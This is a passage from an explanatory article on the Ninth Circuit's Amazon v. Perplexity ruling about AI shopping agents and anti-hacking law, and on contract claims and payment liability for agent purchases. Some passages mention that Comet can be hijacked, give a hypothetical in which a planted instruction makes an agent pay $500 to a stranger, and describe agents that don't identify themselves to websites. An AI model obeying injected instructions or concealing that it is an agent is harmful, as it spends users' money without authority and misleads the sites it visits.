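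Amazon had argued that Perplexity should be responsible for the agent's actions because its servers decide what the agent does. Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without making Apple a visitor to the shop. The comparison is imperfect because Safari doesn't choose a product or decide which button to press next. Smith acknowledged that earlier cases didn't fit agents well. He noted that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and focused on whether it had permission.

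Because the CFAA is a criminal law, courts read any real ambiguity in favour of the accused. Smith thought Amazon's reading could turn ordinary customers into criminals. If Perplexity broke the law by entering Amazon's computers, a customer who told Comet to buy a kettle might be guilty of helping it do so. Smith thought Congress was unlikely to have intended this.

Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly and also covers anyone who causes it, but the court again treated the user as the person responsible.

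The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. The risk that an agent would choose a worse product was too abstract, and it wasn't clear that customers would blame Amazon for the choices of a tool they had decided to use. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said it had since dealt with the problems and the expert hadn't been able to reproduce them fully. Published attacks show that outsiders can hijack Comet, but Amazon needed evidence of a threat to its own store.

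### What the ruling leaves undecided

Smith didn't overturn *Power Ventures*. The court found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so it didn't decide the second point on the CFAA's list, whether access was authorised. A website's refusal may therefore still outweigh its users' consent when an outside company does access the site's computers.

The decision is also preliminary. The court concluded that Amazon would probably lose on the evidence so far, and a trial could produce different evidence. Smith wrote that the court was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The ruling covers only the two anti-hacking laws, and courts in other parts of the United States don't have to follow it.

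Its reasoning fits best when the browser runs on the user's own computer. A remote browser, such as ChatGPT's cloud browser, contacts websites from the provider's computers. The law firm Cooley warns in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* that agents that work this way carry more legal risk. A user who closes a laptop and lets Gemini Spark continue in a remote browser could therefore change the provider's legal position partway through a task.

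A provider of remote browsers could still argue that its customer is the one acting. Eric Goldman, a law professor, compares the Comet case with the *Cablevision* case in comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Cablevision's customers recorded television programmes on the company's equipment, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. The ruling concerned copyright, so it doesn't settle what counts as access under the CFAA.

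The provider's degree of control over the agent matters too. Smith left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity's control could amount to entering Amazon's computers. Someone who asks Comet to buy a particular printer has clearly started that purchase. The user's link to the purchase is weaker if an agent monitors prices for months and decides what to buy and when. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does, which could lead to inconsistent decisions and expensive lawsuits.

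He also asks where the ruling leaves users. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon could try to sue the user instead of Perplexity. An anti-hacking claim against users looks difficult, given Smith's concern about turning customers into criminals, but Amazon could still claim that they broke its terms.

### The case for each side

In August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. It argued that the panel had ignored *Power Ventures* and hadn't respected the district court's findings of fact. It also argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences" (MLex, 2026) and that the ruling weakens their ability to set conditions for agents.

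The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the association argued the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the agent and had left "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions. The News/Media Alliance, which represents news publishers, also filed a brief supporting Amazon.

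Their objection has some merit. The ruling depends on which computer sends the requests, and a company can change that without changing how much its model decides. Two agents could use the same model to make the same purchase, one through the user's laptop and the other through a remote browser. The shop would face nearly the same risk from both, but only the first agent would clearly benefit from the ruling.

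EFF called the outcome right "as both a legal and technical matter", because users operate the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute were concerned about journalists and researchers who study online platforms with browser extensions and similar tools. Volunteers often let those tools work in their own accounts. A broad reading of the CFAA could let a platform stop an investigation of its own conduct by telling the investigators to stay out.

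Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) reports that a Ninth Circuit judge had raised a related worry at the hearing on 11 June, where the panel discussed the "unintended consequences" of applying a decades-old law to AI. The breadth of the CFAA is the best argument for the panel's caution. Amazon may have a fair complaint about agents that hide what they are, but a law with criminal penalties is a harsh way to enforce a rule that agents identify themselves.

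The court refused to rehear the case on 10 September 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### Back in the district court

Amazon returned to the district court on 21 September with an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accused Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit by telling it something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. The August ruling rests on a factual description of what Comet and Perplexity's servers do. If Amazon showed that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the main reason for the ruling would disappear.

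No petition to the Supreme Court had been reported by early December 2026. Amazon normally has 90 days from the refusal of a rehearing to file one, which would give it until 9 December. The court can extend that deadline. Amazon could also wait for a final judgment in the district court and appeal again.

The evening before filing the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

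Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because Meta keeps them in secure storage and Muse can use them without reading them. Both statements could be true, since Meta could store login details without the model seeing them. About three weeks after the block, Muse began signing a few of its requests, which only partly addresses Amazon's complaint about identification.

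An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying that such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Buy with Pro well, since Perplexity placed those orders through its own accounts, but it fits Comet less well because Comet acts in the customer's existing account.

### What websites can still use

Constantin notes that Amazon's actions against both companies rely on contract law. The Ninth Circuit had raised this option in its ruling, where Smith wrote in a footnote that the decision doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service.

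Amazon's terms contain at least two relevant rules. One requires agents to identify themselves. The other is an older ban on "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). The older rule doesn't fit an agent that buys one kettle well, because its wording is mostly about collecting data. eBay adopted more specific wording in February 2026, adding "buy-for-me agents" and bots driven by language models to the automated tools that users may not use without its permission.

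A website has several possible claims, each with its own weakness.

| Claim | Whom the website could sue | What it has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | The agent's provider | The provider entered its computers without permission | A local agent contacts the site from the user's computer |
| Breach of contract | The user, or a provider that accepted the terms | The defendant agreed to the terms and broke them, causing a loss | One customer's agent causes little measurable loss |
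| Interference with a contract | The agent's provider | The provider knew of the terms and led users to break them, causing a loss | The site has to prove intent and harm |
| Trespass to chattels | Whoever sends the traffic | The traffic interfered with its computers and caused harm | A few page visits hardly burden a large site |

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers have accepted its terms, but Perplexity doesn't become a party to them just because a customer uses Comet. Amazon would have a stronger argument about the accounts that Perplexity ran for Buy with Pro, since whoever opened them had to accept Amazon's terms.

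A claim for interference avoids this problem because it applies to a company that causes others to break their contracts. Kaba's letter would help Amazon make this claim, since Perplexity could hardly deny knowing about the identification rule after receiving it.

Website owners have adapted trespass to chattels, an old claim for interference with physical property, to cover their servers. In California, the owner has to show that the visitor damaged the system or impaired how it works. The claim therefore fits a site slowed by thousands of bots better than a shop that objects to how one customer browses.

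Such claims can succeed even when anti-hacking law doesn't help. LinkedIn couldn't rely on the CFAA to keep hiQ off its public pages, but a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. Goldman also cites *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). As he understands the case, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets, and it also passed their requests through its own network addresses. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. RMG's continuing role in the purchases may distinguish it from a company that only supplies software. Perplexity also has a continuing role, because its servers choose each step.

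Contract law gives websites a less severe remedy than criminal law, but it can apply much more widely. Goldman worries that if sites use terms to restrict ordinary visits, people could face legal claims because they didn't check whether each site allowed their software. He also sees why the law should support a site that has clearly refused agents, since operators need to be able to refuse hostile traffic. He concludes that either choice has serious drawbacks.

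Most customers are unlikely to be sued. Amazon would gain little by suing someone over a small purchase, and the lawsuit would anger other customers. A site is more likely to block the agent or close the account, which could leave the user without their order history and digital purchases.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

A user whose agent books a flight on the wrong date usually can't get out of the contract by pointing out that software placed the order. The federal E-SIGN Act recognises contracts made through an "electronic agent" if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person concerned. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, also lets software form a contract even if nobody reviewed its actions. The airline receives an order from a signed-in customer and has little reason to doubt it.

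Under the uniform act, someone who makes a mistake while dealing with a seller's automated system can cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must also report it promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This rule was a response to human slips, such as ordering 100 books instead of 10. It fits poorly here because the agent made the error rather than the user, and the airline's checkout probably displayed the date before payment. The user would most likely depend on the airline's refund policy.

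Payment law doesn't help much with a mistaken purchase either, because it protects people from unauthorised payments. Under the Truth in Lending Act, a credit card holder owes at most $50 if someone uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority and the holder gets no benefit. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects debit cards and bank transfers similarly, though customers can lose more if they report the problem late. A user who told an agent to buy a flight gave it authority to pay for one, so the bank would probably treat the payment as authorised. Google's guidance for auto browse also makes the user responsible for mistaken purchases.

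A hijacked purchase is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks only for a summary, but a planted instruction makes the agent pay $500 to a stranger. The user can argue that they never authorised the payment and got nothing from it. The bank can reply that the user gave the agent access to the account. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act generally doesn't protect customers from someone they have given a card or login to, until they tell the bank to withdraw that access. But the act refers to a person, and it is unclear whether a court would apply this exception to software under an attacker's control.

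The Ninth Circuit's description of the agent as the user's tool could help the bank, because it suggests that the user made the payment. But Smith limited that reasoning to computer access, so a court could view a payment differently. The user's position is much stronger if the hijacked agent only reveals a card number and the attacker then uses it, because the payment is then made by someone without the user's authority.

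Users might also try to recover the money from the agent's provider. Smith expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers negligence. A user claiming negligence would have to show that the provider failed to take reasonable care, and the provider would point to its warnings and the terms the user accepted.

If the bank treats an online card payment as unauthorised, it usually takes the money back from the shop. The shop can then lose both the product and the payment, even though the order came through a customer's genuine account. A signed record of what the user approved, such as a mandate under Google's payments protocol, would help settle the dispute.
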